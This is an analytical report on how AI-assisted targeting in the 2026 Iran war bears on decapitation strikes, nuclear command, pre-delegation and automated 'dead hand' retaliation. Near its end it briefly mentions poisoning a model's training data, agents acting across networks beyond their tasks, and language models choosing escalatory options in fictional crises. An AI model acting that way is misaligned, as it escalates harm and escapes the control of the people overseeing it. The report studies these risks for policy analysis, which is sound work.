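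*Hacked traffic cameras and US intelligence* (Shalev and Diamond, 2026) quotes an Israeli source who described the whole system as an AI-powered "target production machine." The system took in satellite images, intercepted communications and reports from spies, and produced a 14-digit map coordinate. A team of analysts and engineers checked its recommendations. In *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), Raz Zimmt, a former member of Israel's signals intelligence unit, said that AI let Israel use data it had always been able to collect but could not process.

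It is harder to establish how much AI helped to find Khamenei himself. NPR's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026) reports that a senior Israeli defence official credited the hacked cameras, though NPR had not independently confirmed the Financial Times account of how Israel combined its data. But the Financial Times' own sources said that the Americans had something more concrete, a human source. *How CIA intelligence enabled the strike that killed Iran’s supreme leader* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted by The Irish Times, says that the CIA had tracked Khamenei for months and learned that he would be at the compound that Saturday morning. For much of the previous year, Israel had also monitored his almost weekly meetings with his closest advisers. A well-placed spy and knowledge of these regular meetings might have been enough to find him without AI.

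AI probably made more difference to the number of people Israel could track down. Confirming sightings of one person and discarding false ones used to take a lot of work, and Israel had automated much of it. By late March its military claimed to have killed more than 250 other senior Iranian officials. An attacker trying to prevent retaliation also has to find the leader's successors, so this increase in scale may matter more than the death of one leader whose office address was well known.

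Khamenei also made himself easy to reach. The Irish Times reports that he had two bunkers that Israel's bombs could not have penetrated, but on the morning of the strike he was above ground in his residence. During the shorter war of June 2025, he had probably gone underground and stopped communicating, and Israel's defence minister said there had been no opportunity to target him. Donald Trump said at the time that the United States knew where Khamenei was hiding. If both men were right, the bunker protected Khamenei even after he had been located.

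His son Mojtaba was badly injured in the February strike but survived, partly because he had walked into an adjoining garden. He then became supreme leader. Ynet's *Hasn't used a phone, computer for over 150 days* (2026) reports that by August he had not used either device for more than 150 days, and that Israeli and American intelligence were relying on spies and leakers to locate him. If a leader produces no data, AI has nothing to sort, although the people around him may be less careful. One Israeli official said that guards who can't use a phone at work will check it as soon as their shift ends.

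A leader whom the enemy can't find may also be hard for his own forces to reach. Israeli officials said in March that Mojtaba made decisions only "from time to time" and was largely isolated. An attacker may therefore get part of the benefit of a decapitation strike just by forcing a leader to hide.

### Following command posts that move

Iranian commanders moved into mobile posts after Israel destroyed their fixed headquarters. The Israeli military claimed to have hit one of these posts in Tehran on 1 April (Iran International, 2026). A former senior Israeli officer said that in June 2025 Israel adjusted a strike on Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded Iran's missile forces, as he moved from an office to a nearby apartment. Both claims come from the Israeli side and describe its successes, so they don't show how many moving targets escaped.

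AI shortens the time between taking a picture and recognising what is in it. Suppose a satellite photographs a command vehicle, analysts need two hours to spot it, and a missile then takes 30 minutes to arrive. At 40 km/h, the vehicle could be 100 km away when the missile arrives. If software spots it within seconds, the vehicle can be at most about 20 km away. That makes the area to search 25 times smaller, but still more than 1,200 square kilometres. Better image analysis can't shorten the missile's flight, so to hit the vehicle the attacker would have to keep watching it and use a weapon that can change course.

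Aircraft overhead make that far easier. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Israeli drones patrolled Iran constantly once its air defences had collapsed. A first strike on a nuclear-armed state would have to succeed before the attacker controlled the sky, and drones gathering over the capital would warn the defender.

Well before this war, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press claimed in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that accurate weapons and improved sensing were making nuclear forces much easier to destroy. They estimated that the chance of an American submarine-launched warhead destroying a hardened silo had risen from 9 percent in 1985 to 80 percent. They also examined how radar satellites and drones could search North Korea's roads for mobile missiles. Lieber and Press were writing about weapons, but the same kind of search could be used against command vehicles, which also have to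 hide on roads.

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a 2018 RAND Corporation report by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, describes workshops with nuclear and AI experts. Some participants doubted that AI would ever track mobile missiles well enough to matter, some thought it might undermine a country's ability to retaliate, and others expected that an enemy could fool it. Geist developed this last point in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), arguing that AI could also help a defender hide and deceive. In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubted that AI would soon give any government enough confidence to attempt a disarming strike on a major nuclear power.

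Iran's missile launchers provide a partial test. Five weeks into the war, American intelligence assessed that about half were still intact (Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues, *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*). The Pentagon called that account "completely wrong". Israel's estimate was 20 to 25 percent, but it excluded launchers buried or trapped in tunnels. By early May, American intelligence thought Iran still had about 70 percent of its mobile launchers and that about 90 percent of its underground missile sites were at least partly usable (*Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*, a New York Times report in the Oman Observer, 2026).

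The launchers survived because Iran had spent decades building tunnels and its crews moved after firing. American commanders were also short of bunker-busting bombs and were saving some for a possible war in Asia, so they often sealed the entrances instead of destroying what was inside. This shows that two of the world's best-equipped air forces could find a site and still fail to put it out of use, so the surviving launchers are poor evidence that AI failed to find the sites.

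### Mapping the links and timing the strikes

American forces did much of their targeting with a different system from Israel's, the Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir. Maven combines radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). It also suggests which unit should attack a target and with what weapon. Maven included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

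Accounts of Claude's role differ. Klare writes that the combined system could list targets by type, including communications nodes and senior commanders, and rank them by importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that helps people use Maven's other parts but does not recommend targets. Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". "Target identification" could fit either description. None of these accounts credits Claude or Maven with finding Khamenei, and Israel handled the hunt for leaders in the campaign.

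With Maven, the United States struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign in Iran, according to the Washington Post report in The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. The White House later gave a total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, more than 2,000 of them connected with command and control. The average after the first day was therefore roughly 325 a day, which suggests that planners had probably prepared much of the opening list in advance. An attacker planning a decapitation strike could also prepare its list in advance, and would gain less from speed than from having the right targets on it.

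A fast system can also process bad data quickly. On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. American intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a military base, years after a fence had separated it from the base. Officials blamed human error and thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. If records of command posts are equally out of date, an attacker could destroy a building that enemy commanders left years ago and believe the strike had worked.

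Software can map a command network by analysing which stations exchange the most messages and which would be hardest to replace. This works best on links in regular use. A backup link may carry no traffic until a war begins, and couriers or a command missile such as Perimeter's may never appear in the data. In Iran, Israel could look up some of this information without inferring it, because it had broken into the databases where Iranian security forces recorded their crisis headquarters and the leaders' fallback locations.

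Iran had also made its officials easier to spy on by routing its internet traffic through central hubs, so that the government could cut off citizens' access. A former Western intelligence official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a secret intrusion into those hubs would let Israel see officials' messages.

The attacker then has to time the strikes to land close together, before the survivors can scatter. In February 2026 Israel hit several places in Tehran at the same moment. Israel and the United States had planned a night attack, but moved it to the morning when they learned that Khamenei would be meeting his officials then. Software that matches weapons to targets could make such late changes easier, though there are no reports that AI was used to rework this plan.

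A well-timed strike still fails to kill leaders who are somewhere else. In early March Israel bombed the building in Qom where it expected dozens of members of the Assembly of Experts, the body that chooses the supreme leader, to gather. The members met online and were unharmed. An Israeli official later said the purpose was to stop the meeting. That may be true, but an official might also say it to explain away a failed attempt to kill them.

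### Attacking networks

The American campaign began with cyber and space operations. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said these operations had left Iran "without the ability to see, coordinate, or respond effectively", according to NPR. Near Khamenei's compound, Israel disrupted parts of about a dozen phone towers so that his guards' phones would seem busy if someone called to warn them. The reports do not attribute any of these operations to AI.

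Caine's claim fits the opening minutes better than the rest of the day. Iran reportedly fired 137 missiles and 209 drones at the United Arab Emirates alone that day. Interrupting a few phone calls long enough to kill someone is much easier than stopping a whole country's forces from firing.

AI might do more of the work in cyberattacks on command systems in future. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks, partly on simulated networks. Even a strong result in these tests would not directly show that a model could attack nuclear command networks, which may be cut off from the internet and have several backups.

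An attacker can sometimes reach an isolated network through software or equipment that its owner trusts. The United States and Israel got Stuxnet, the malicious code exposed in 2010, into an isolated Iranian uranium enrichment plant. But they had detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment, and an AI model can't easily acquire that kind of knowledge about a nuclear command system from outside. The attacker would also have trouble building a realistic copy of the system to practise on.

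Testers can rerun a simulation after a failure, but a failed intrusion in a real attack on nuclear command might alert the victim, which could then change its codes or disperse its forces. Even a successful intrusion might disable only one of several links. China, for instance, can use couriers if its electronic links fail. A model could also expose a secret operation by entering systems it had not been told to attack.

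Tests on simulated networks may still understate the danger. A government could spend several years using AI to find software flaws, with experts checking the AI's work, and attack only when it had access to many systems, rather than rely on a single unsupervised run.

### How Iran kept firing without its leaders

Iran's forces began firing at the Gulf states within hours of Khamenei's death. When Al Jazeera asked Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi about an attack on Oman, which had been mediating between Tehran and Washington, he replied that it "was not our choice". He said military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were following general instructions "given to them in advance", according to Arab Times' *Iran’s military units are acting independently* (2026). If so, Iran had pre-delegated the use of conventional weapons.

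President Masoud Pezeshkian gave a similar explanation. The New Arab's *Iran’s Pezeshkian backtracks on apology after conservative backlash* quoted him as saying that Iran's armed forces, left without commanders, had "acted on their own authority". On 7 March he apologised to neighbouring countries and said the forces should stop attacking those countries unless they attacked Iran. Missiles and drones kept flying toward the Gulf that day. Gambrell, Mednick and Magdy (2026) noted in *Iran sends conflicting signals on war* that the Revolutionary Guard, which controls the missiles, had answered only to Khamenei and appeared to be choosing its own targets.

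Both men had a diplomatic reason to blame isolated units, because it let them avoid responsibility for bombing countries they hoped to keep out of the war. *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles*, published by the Middle East Forum, an American advocacy group, argues that the first-day attack on the Emirates was so large that it looks planned and coordinated. That is a reasonable objection to the idea that scattered crews were improvising, but a weaker objection to what Araghchi said, because units following a prewar plan could also fire together.

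Other Iranian statements suggest that Iran had prepared for such an attack. Araghchi boasted that a "Decentralized Mosaic Defense" let Iran decide when and how the war would end, whatever happened to the capital, according to ANA's *Iran Says It Will Decide When and How War Ends, Araghchi Asserts* (2026). Before the war, Khamenei had reportedly named four layers of successors for each key post and authorised a small group of officials to decide on their own if communications failed. Gulf News' *Khamenei takes steps to secure succession amid assassination fears* attributes this to a newspaper report based on sources close to the leadership. Naming successors is a form of devolution that would have kept the government running, and the instructions to military units would have allowed missile launches to continue in the meantime.

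The attack on Oman, if Araghchi told the truth about it, shows a risk of delegating. Units that could not consult the capital hit a country that Iran's leaders wanted as an intermediary. Pezeshkian's failure to stop the attacks on the Gulf is more ambiguous. His order may not have reached the units, or the Guard may have ignored it, especially since another member of the interim leadership council publicly promised that the attacks would continue.

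The rate of fire fell sharply. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said on 19 March that missile attacks on American forces were down 90 percent. Damage to launchers, a decision to save missiles and the loss of commanders could each explain part of the drop. A drop that large can make a conventional campaign bearable, but if the missiles were nuclear, the remaining 10 percent could still destroy several cities.

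Iran also replaced the dead commanders. PBS's *6 months in, Iran's leaders are defying the U.S.* reported that Ahmad Vahidi, the Guard's acting commander since his predecessor died alongside Khamenei, had been confirmed in the post six months into the war. A ceasefire agreement collapsed in June, and DW reported around the start of September that the two sides had recently exchanged fire again.

This does not show that a nuclear-armed Iran would have delegated authority over its nuclear weapons in the same way. It could have given missile crews broad permission to fire conventional warheads while keeping the nuclear ones in locked storage. North Korea and other nuclear states may still see the war as a reason to prepare for the loss of their leaders.

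### Why a nuclear target demands near-perfect success

Israel could miss some Iranian officials and still call its campaign a success, but an attacker trying to prevent nuclear retaliation can't accept many misses, because one surviving leader with codes and a working radio may be enough to order it.

Suppose a state has ten independent command nodes, any one of which can send a launch order. If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each node, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent, which leaves about a 40 percent chance of retaliation. With thirty nodes, closer to Press's estimate of a few dozen critical points in the American system, the attack would usually fail.

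| Chance of destroying each node | Chance of destroying all 10 | Chance of destroying all 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 86% |

The table also shows why a modest improvement from AI could matter. If the chance of destroying each node rises from 90 to 95 percent, the chance of destroying all ten rises from 35 to 60 percent. At 99 percent per node, it reaches 90 percent. A government that already feared its enemy would attack might find those odds tempting.

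The attacker could also use more weapons. Two independent shots at each node, each with a 95 percent chance of success, would raise the chance of destroying all ten to about 98 percent. The second shot helps if the first missile is faulty, but not if the commander has left the building. A second bomb may also do little against a bunker too deep for either bomb to reach the commander. Nuclear weapons could destroy some shelters that conventional bombs can't, but the attacker would then have started a nuclear war while trying to avoid retaliation.

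Real attempts would not be fully independent, and this could help either side. If the same software finds every node and works well, the attacker may destroy all ten more often than estimated in the table. But a decoy that fools the software in one place may fool it everywhere. If defenders discover that an enemy is watching through their traffic cameras, they could leave the cameras running and send guards to empty buildings. Israeli generals used a simpler version of this trick before the war by moving their cars from their usual spaces at headquarters in case Iranian spies were watching.

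The calculation also assumes that the attacker knows how many nodes exist. If an eleventh node is missing from the attacker's data, destroying the other ten still leaves someone able to order retaliation. Press's point about delay makes the attacker's task easier, since it may be enough to silence a node until other weapons have destroyed the missiles. But against a state with submarines at sea, which can wait hours or days for an order, the attacker would have to keep every surviving node silent for at least as long.

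## Would AI-enabled strikes make pre-delegation and automation more likely?

AI-enabled strikes would probably push some states toward pre-delegation or automation, but most nuclear states have other ways to respond that leave the launch decision with their leaders. The pressure is greatest on states with small arsenals and nearby enemies, such as Pakistan and North Korea. No public evidence from 2025 or 2026 shows that any state has given officers or machines new launch authority because of AI.

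### How AI changes the odds

In the simple model used earlier, the chance of retaliation is R = (1 − d) + d × g, where *d* is the chance that an attack cuts off command before anyone sends a launch order, and *g* is the chance that a delegated or automatic release then works. AI mostly affects *d*. An attacker has to find every post and link that matters, disable them, and do both before the order goes out, so *d* is the product of three chances. The figures in this table are invented, and *g* is set at 0.7.

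| | Finds everything | Disables it | Beats the order | d | R without delegation | Points delegation adds to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 10.5 |
| Attacker uses AI | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 23.5 |
| Both sides use AI | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 10.5 |

When only the attacker has AI, the attacker tracks leaders better, and its faster planning gives them less warning. The chance of disabling a target stays the same, because better software doesn't help a bomb reach a deeper bunker. Even so, both *d* and the benefit of delegating more than double.

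If the defender also has AI, its warning software detects an attack sooner, giving the leader more time to send an order. Decoys hide some command posts, and a network that reroutes messages around broken links is harder to disable. This case is more speculative because no public evidence shows that any state has built AI decoys or self-repairing links for its nuclear command.

AI may also make an attack on nuclear command more likely. A government that would never start a nuclear war might still fire conventional missiles at a headquarters if software made them accurate enough for the attack to succeed. A nervous leader would take this possibility into account, although the model omits it.

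Leaders act on their estimate of *d*, which may be far from the true value. A leader who estimates 0.34 when the true value is 0.15 will delegate and accept the full risk of a mistaken launch, but won't get most of the benefit he expects. An enemy that makes the same error may attack because it expects a 66 percent chance of retaliation when the true chance is 85 percent. Decoys can widen the enemy's error, because they lower the true *d* but give an enemy fooled by them no reason to lower its estimate. In that case they protect the leader without deterring the enemy.

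AI makes such errors hard to correct. Soviet analysts could count Pershing II missiles and debate their range, but software doesn't appear in satellite images, and an update can change what it does overnight. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2025), warns that AI adds most to the danger when both the attacker and the target think it makes an attack more likely to succeed. Shanahan similarly argues that the mere perception that a defending state is reducing human oversight of its nuclear weapons could be destabilising.

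### Who feels the pressure

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), another SIPRI study, makes the main case that AI strengthens the dynamic. It argues that AI makes non-nuclear weapons more dangerous to nuclear command. For example, anti-satellite weapons can hit the satellites that provide warning and carry orders, and AI can make cyberattacks on command networks more effective. Countries without nuclear weapons can acquire some of these tools, so a nuclear state may have to worry about more enemies.

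Su and colleagues report that Ukraine's AI-guided drones damaged Russian early-warning radars, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. SIPRI (2026) called the June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia unprecedented. Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024 lists drones among the aerospace attacks that might justify nuclear use. But Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response to the strikes, and no public evidence shows that it changed who may launch them.

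Su and colleagues expect threatened states to automate more, build more varied forces, or adopt launch on warning. They do not list pre-delegation, perhaps because they worry more about the survival of missiles and submarines than about the survival of leaders, and giving officers authority to launch does not help if their weapons have been destroyed.

SIPRI also expects large, varied arsenals to remain fairly secure in the near term, because even if AI found every silo, airbase and submarine, an attacker would still need a great deal of firepower to destroy them. It thinks smaller forces, such as those of Pakistan, India and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. This assessment covers only weapons, and the command systems in any of these states could be easier to disable.

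### An American "dead hand"

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) proposed an automated response system, arguing that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving the president too little time to respond. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch.

They saw four possible solutions. The United States could build forces able to survive a surprise attack, such as missiles that move by road and rail, or it could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. It could station missiles close to its enemies, so that those enemies also had only minutes to respond and would prefer to negotiate. Or it could build an AI system that detected an attack, picked a response from those the president had already approved, and ordered forces to carry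 it out.

Stationing missiles near an enemy is roughly what NATO did with the Pershing II, an approach Lowther and McGiffin credit with producing the INF Treaty. The deployment also gave Soviet commanders a reason to fire early. If the decapitation argument is right, stationing missiles near Russia and China would put their leaders under the same pressure the United States wanted to escape.

They were less committed to an automated system than their title suggests, writing that AI was "no panacea" and that their main concern was the shrinking time to respond, whichever option the country chose. Five years later, though, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, also published by War on the Rocks, an American defence website, described the system in more detail. A new president would go through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the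 software would process warning data and show the president the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would carry out that response. In a crisis, the president could switch to automatic and tell the enemy about the switch.

In automatic mode, the American system would retaliate on warning of incoming weapons, with no crew involved. Perimeter, in most accounts, launches only after it detects nuclear explosions and a crew makes the final decision. A false alarm could therefore start a war under the American system even if it would not trigger Perimeter.

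Lowther and McGiffin propose that several algorithms of different design must agree before the system passes on an assessment, and that people step in if the algorithms disagree. If three algorithms each have a 1 percent chance of mistaking a harmless event for an attack, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three make the mistake is one in a million. But if they all rely on the same satellite and its data are wrong, three algorithms may be little better than one. Radar can confirm what the satellites have detected, as it does in the present American system, but waiting for it uses up some of the minutes the system is meant to save.

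The 2019 article drew mostly critical replies. Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center at the time, told a conference that his immediate answer was "No. We do not", according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019). He otherwise strongly supported military AI. A reply published by CSIS said the article might be right about the problem but was wrong about the solution.

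*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien 2019) also rejected the diagnosis. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is hard to track, but on a long flight it is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives the president more time. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo would struggle to reach Washington and could not reach Strategic Command in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast could hit the capital with little warning, but this had been true for decades. O'Brien thought the United States could address this threat more cheaply by adding mobile command posts and backup links, giving its submarines letters of last resort like Britain's, or making the next Air Force One capable of refueling in flight.

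O'Brien also doubted that a machine could cope with a real war, in which the enemy feeds it false data and destroys its sensors. A program that plays the board game Go, by contrast, always knows where the pieces are. He asked how a system cautious enough to ignore missing or strange data would do better than the people it replaced.

Lowther (2019) complained in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that the critics expected AI to be perfect, but not people. He also warned against assuming that AI's limits would last another ten years. He was right about that, since AI has improved enormously since 2019. But more capable software still has no record of real nuclear attacks to learn from, and an enemy can attack its sensors as easily as before. O'Brien's cheaper measures also remain available, and they work even if no one trusts the software.

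### Advising, relaying and deciding

AI could do three quite different jobs in nuclear command, and the argument over a "dead hand" concerns only one of them.

Software that advises a leader on warnings of attack leaves the decision with him. It might give him extra minutes, which lowers *d*, but it might also give him a convincing false alarm or miss a stealthy attack. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, decided not to report a missile warning from a partly automated system, and the warning was false. A leader who has learned to trust his software may not doubt it as Petrov did. NTI (2025), an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, interviewed 32 experts for a study prompted by the concern that a human in the loop may not be enough if AI and other technologies make the human's information unreliable.

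Advice from software could also make pre-delegation seem safer to leaders. Software that combined many weak signals might help an officer who has lost contact with the capital judge whether his leaders are dead. But if an enemy had tampered with it, the same software could mislead the officer into launching while the leaders were still alive.

Software that relays orders could route them around damaged links. It would not need to interpret them, and crews would still check the orders' authentication codes. Like burying a cable, rerouting would raise the chance of retaliation without letting anyone else decide to launch. The main danger is that a fault or intrusion could spread through connected systems and block every route at once.

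In the earlier example, having software instead of an officer decide whether to launch raised the chance of retaliation by only 4 percentage points. Better AI might make the software's decisions more reliable, but the increase would not be much larger as long as most officers would launch.

### Attacks that look like decapitation

A state may believe that its nuclear command is under attack when its enemy does not intend to attack it. James Acton's 2018 article *Escalation through Entanglement* describes how this could start a nuclear war by accident. Armed forces often use the same satellites, radars and communication links for nuclear and conventional operations. For instance, American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks and can trigger missile defences. An enemy might blind them to help its conventional missiles get through, and American leaders might conclude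 that a nuclear strike was coming.

AI could make this worse by speeding up conventional war. A campaign against a nuclear state like the American one in Iran could destroy many shared links in the first hours, before anyone had worked out which of them also carried nuclear orders. SIPRI gives the example of an AI-assisted cyberattack on a satellite system that supports both conventional and nuclear forces, where the victim responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. Software could also help planners avoid such targets, but only if they knew which ones were shared, and the defender has good reason to keep that secret.

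Some nuclear states have said that attacks of this kind might lead them to use nuclear weapons. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States would consider a nuclear response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". A leader who takes such threats seriously might expect an enemy to misread a conventional strike, and might prepare his own forces for that.

Cyber intrusions are even harder to interpret. A spy who breaks into a command network to read messages may have the same access as a saboteur who plans to shut it down. Suppose a leader thinks *d* is 0.2 if his links are sound and 0.7 if an enemy can switch some of them off. His engineers then find hostile code and judge that there is a 40 percent chance it can switch off links. His estimate of *d* doubles from 0.2 to 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.4, even if the intruder only wanted information.

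Chinese and American experts, in a dialogue cited by Su and colleagues, identified several cyber risks to stability, including spying on nuclear command and the risk that a third party might attack to provoke a conflict. If AI makes intrusions easier, defenders will probably find more of them and be less sure who is responsible. Engineers can remove the code they find, but they can't be sure they have found all of it. This uncertainty gives a leader a reason to arrange a way to retaliate without the network, such as by giving an officer authority in advance.

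### Reasons to hold back

Most leaders dislike giving up control, and AI does not change that. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both stressed human control over nuclear decisions. Such statements are easy to make, but they match how both countries have behaved.

States with submarines at sea also have less need to delegate, because the crews can wait for an order. AI could weaken this protection if it made submarines much easier to find. A 2024 study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, warned of this and recommended adding road-mobile missiles as insurance, which the president would still control.

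AI also adds new ways to fail. An enemy could corrupt a model's training data, and because the model is opaque, the damage might go unnoticed until a crisis. Shanahan fears that small errors could spread between connected models and produce results that nobody programmed. He also worries about AI agents that act across networks on their own, because it is harder to specify everything an agent must not do than to give it a task. SIPRI cites a 2024 experiment in which language models often chose escalatory options in fictional crises. Those models are now old, so the experiment is weak evidence about current ones, but any state wanting to rely on a newer model would have to test it in the same kind of artificial setting.

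These problems could slow the use of AI in nuclear command without making pre-delegation less attractive. A government that feared decapitation and distrusted software might rely on officers instead.

### What five states would probably do

Russia already has Perimeter and can launch on warning, so it would probably keep and improve both. AI-guided attacks on its radars make launch on warning less dependable, which gives Russia more reason to rely on Perimeter. But Perimeter's sensors would not register a decapitation strike with conventional missiles. To cover that threat, Russia would have to loosen Perimeter's conditions for launch, which would make a mistaken launch much more likely, or arrange for surviving generals to give the order. Su and colleagues report that Russian experts broadly agree that people should stay at the centre of nuclear decisions, though the government has not stated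 a clear position on AI. Russia's Poseidon torpedo will reportedly steer itself once deployed, but this does not show that a machine would be allowed to decide to launch it.

China seems most likely to choose launch on warning and a larger arsenal, since both let the party's leaders keep control of the decision to retaliate. Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of the missile force, claimed in 2020 that China could react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before enemy weapons landed. The Pentagon's assessments imply a later date for this ability, and he may have been boasting. China is building a network of satellites and radars that could provide it, but Su and colleagues find no direct link between AI and this work so far. Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai researcher, has warned that people may doubt the decisions of an opaque system in an emergency. If China delegates anything, it will probably start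 with submarines.

Pakistan has the least time. After India's BrahMos cruise missiles hit Nur Khan air base in May 2025, an adviser to the prime minister said that Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues say these missiles use AI for guidance and target recognition, and think the episode gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use AI to respond faster. But faster software would not solve the adviser's problem, because a missile's flight path doesn't show which kind of warhead it carries. Launch on warning is also hardly possible in 45 seconds. Pakistan's realistic choices are to protect and disperse its commanders or to give officers authority early in a crisis. It will probably do some of both, since the army's dominance makes delegation easier. There is no public evidence of AI in Pakistan's nuclear command, and in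 2024 Pakistan endorsed an international text that calls for human control.

North Korea is the state most likely to announce that it has automated retaliation, whether or not it has. *Nuclear Weapons Issues & The Accelerating Arms Race* (2026), a newsletter from the American disarmament group NukeWatch, reports that Kim Jong Un formalised a "nuclear trigger" system at the ruling party's Ninth Congress in early 2026. It says the system dates from 2023 and would allow "automatic" retaliation. Kim has also called for AI-driven military technology, but the newsletter gives no evidence that the trigger system uses AI, and the description would also fit a standing order to launch. Kim may prefer a machine to officers who could overthrow him, but a machine could wrongly register his death after a telephone exchange was bombed, and launch a strike that led to his country's destruction.

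The United States would probably keep protecting its command system and use AI for warning and advice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* predicts that AI will appear first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" but keep it subordinate to people. Shanahan quotes this testimony and writes in the same article that there is no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into nuclear command. Cotton's and Shanahan's statements can both be true if the AI stays in neighbouring intelligence and planning systems.

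## Does automatic or delegated retaliation deter attack, and are there safer answers?

Automatic or delegated retaliation can deter an attack only if the enemy suspects that it exists and thinks it might work. Nobody has opened a war by trying to kill the leaders of a nuclear-armed state, but that doesn't show that such retaliation deters, because governments had other reasons not to try, such as missile submarines they couldn't find. The evidence that automation adds to deterrence comes from theory and a few survey experiments, and it suggests a modest effect that may help aggressors more than frightened defenders.

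### The doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined an extreme form of automatic retaliation in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. A computer connected to a stockpile of hydrogen bombs would explode them all if it detected a nuclear attack, covering the earth in fallout, and nobody could intervene. Kahn accepted that some planners would find this threat highly credible, but he did not want the United States to build the machine.

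Automatic retaliation is appealing because of a weakness in ordinary threats. Once an enemy has destroyed a country, retaliation can't bring it back, so a surviving leader might see no point in killing millions more people, and the enemy might count on that. A machine doesn't make that judgment, so a leader who switches it on has committed himself in advance. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) compares nuclear crises to a game of chicken, where two drivers speed toward each other and one can win by throwing his steering wheel out of the car.

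This argument is less relevant to decapitation than it looks, because a leader who fears decapitation worries mainly that nobody will be *able* to order retaliation. In the earlier example, an officer with advance authority solved most of that problem. Removing human choice matters much more when the enemy doubts that anyone would carry out the threat, as with a threat to start a nuclear war over a small piece of conquered territory.

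Secrecy weakens the deterrent effect of both automatic and delegated retaliation. In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the president's adviser explains that "the whole point of the Doomsday Machine is lost" if you keep it secret, a line quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019). Moscow kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter an American president who had never heard of it, although it could still have calmed Soviet leaders, as Valery Yarynich argued.

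A rumour of delegation might be enough to deter attack, though. In the same example, the chance of retaliation was 0.4 without delegation and 0.82 with it. An enemy that believes delegation exists with probability *q* will expect retaliation with probability 0.4 + 0.42*q*. If it also sees a 0.5 chance of being attacked if it waits, it will prefer to wait once it puts the chance of retaliation above 0.5, which happens when *q* passes about 0.24. But a state could create that much suspicion by bluffing, and an enemy that knows this may discount what it hears.

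### What the survey experiments found

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more effective. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against the invading forces. In one version, people control the launch. In the other, Putin announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed his orders.

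| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Design | Each person read one version | Each person read one version | Each person read both, in random order |
| Expected chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% in both versions |
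| Support for defying the threat | Lower with automation | Lower, but the difference may be chance | About 9 points lower with automation |
| Expected chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No clear difference |

In the first study, 20 percent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent for the ordinary one. Between 42 and 47 percent still supported defying it, depending on the version. The first study explicitly told people that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed those sentences from the later studies because the wording might have exaggerated the contrast.

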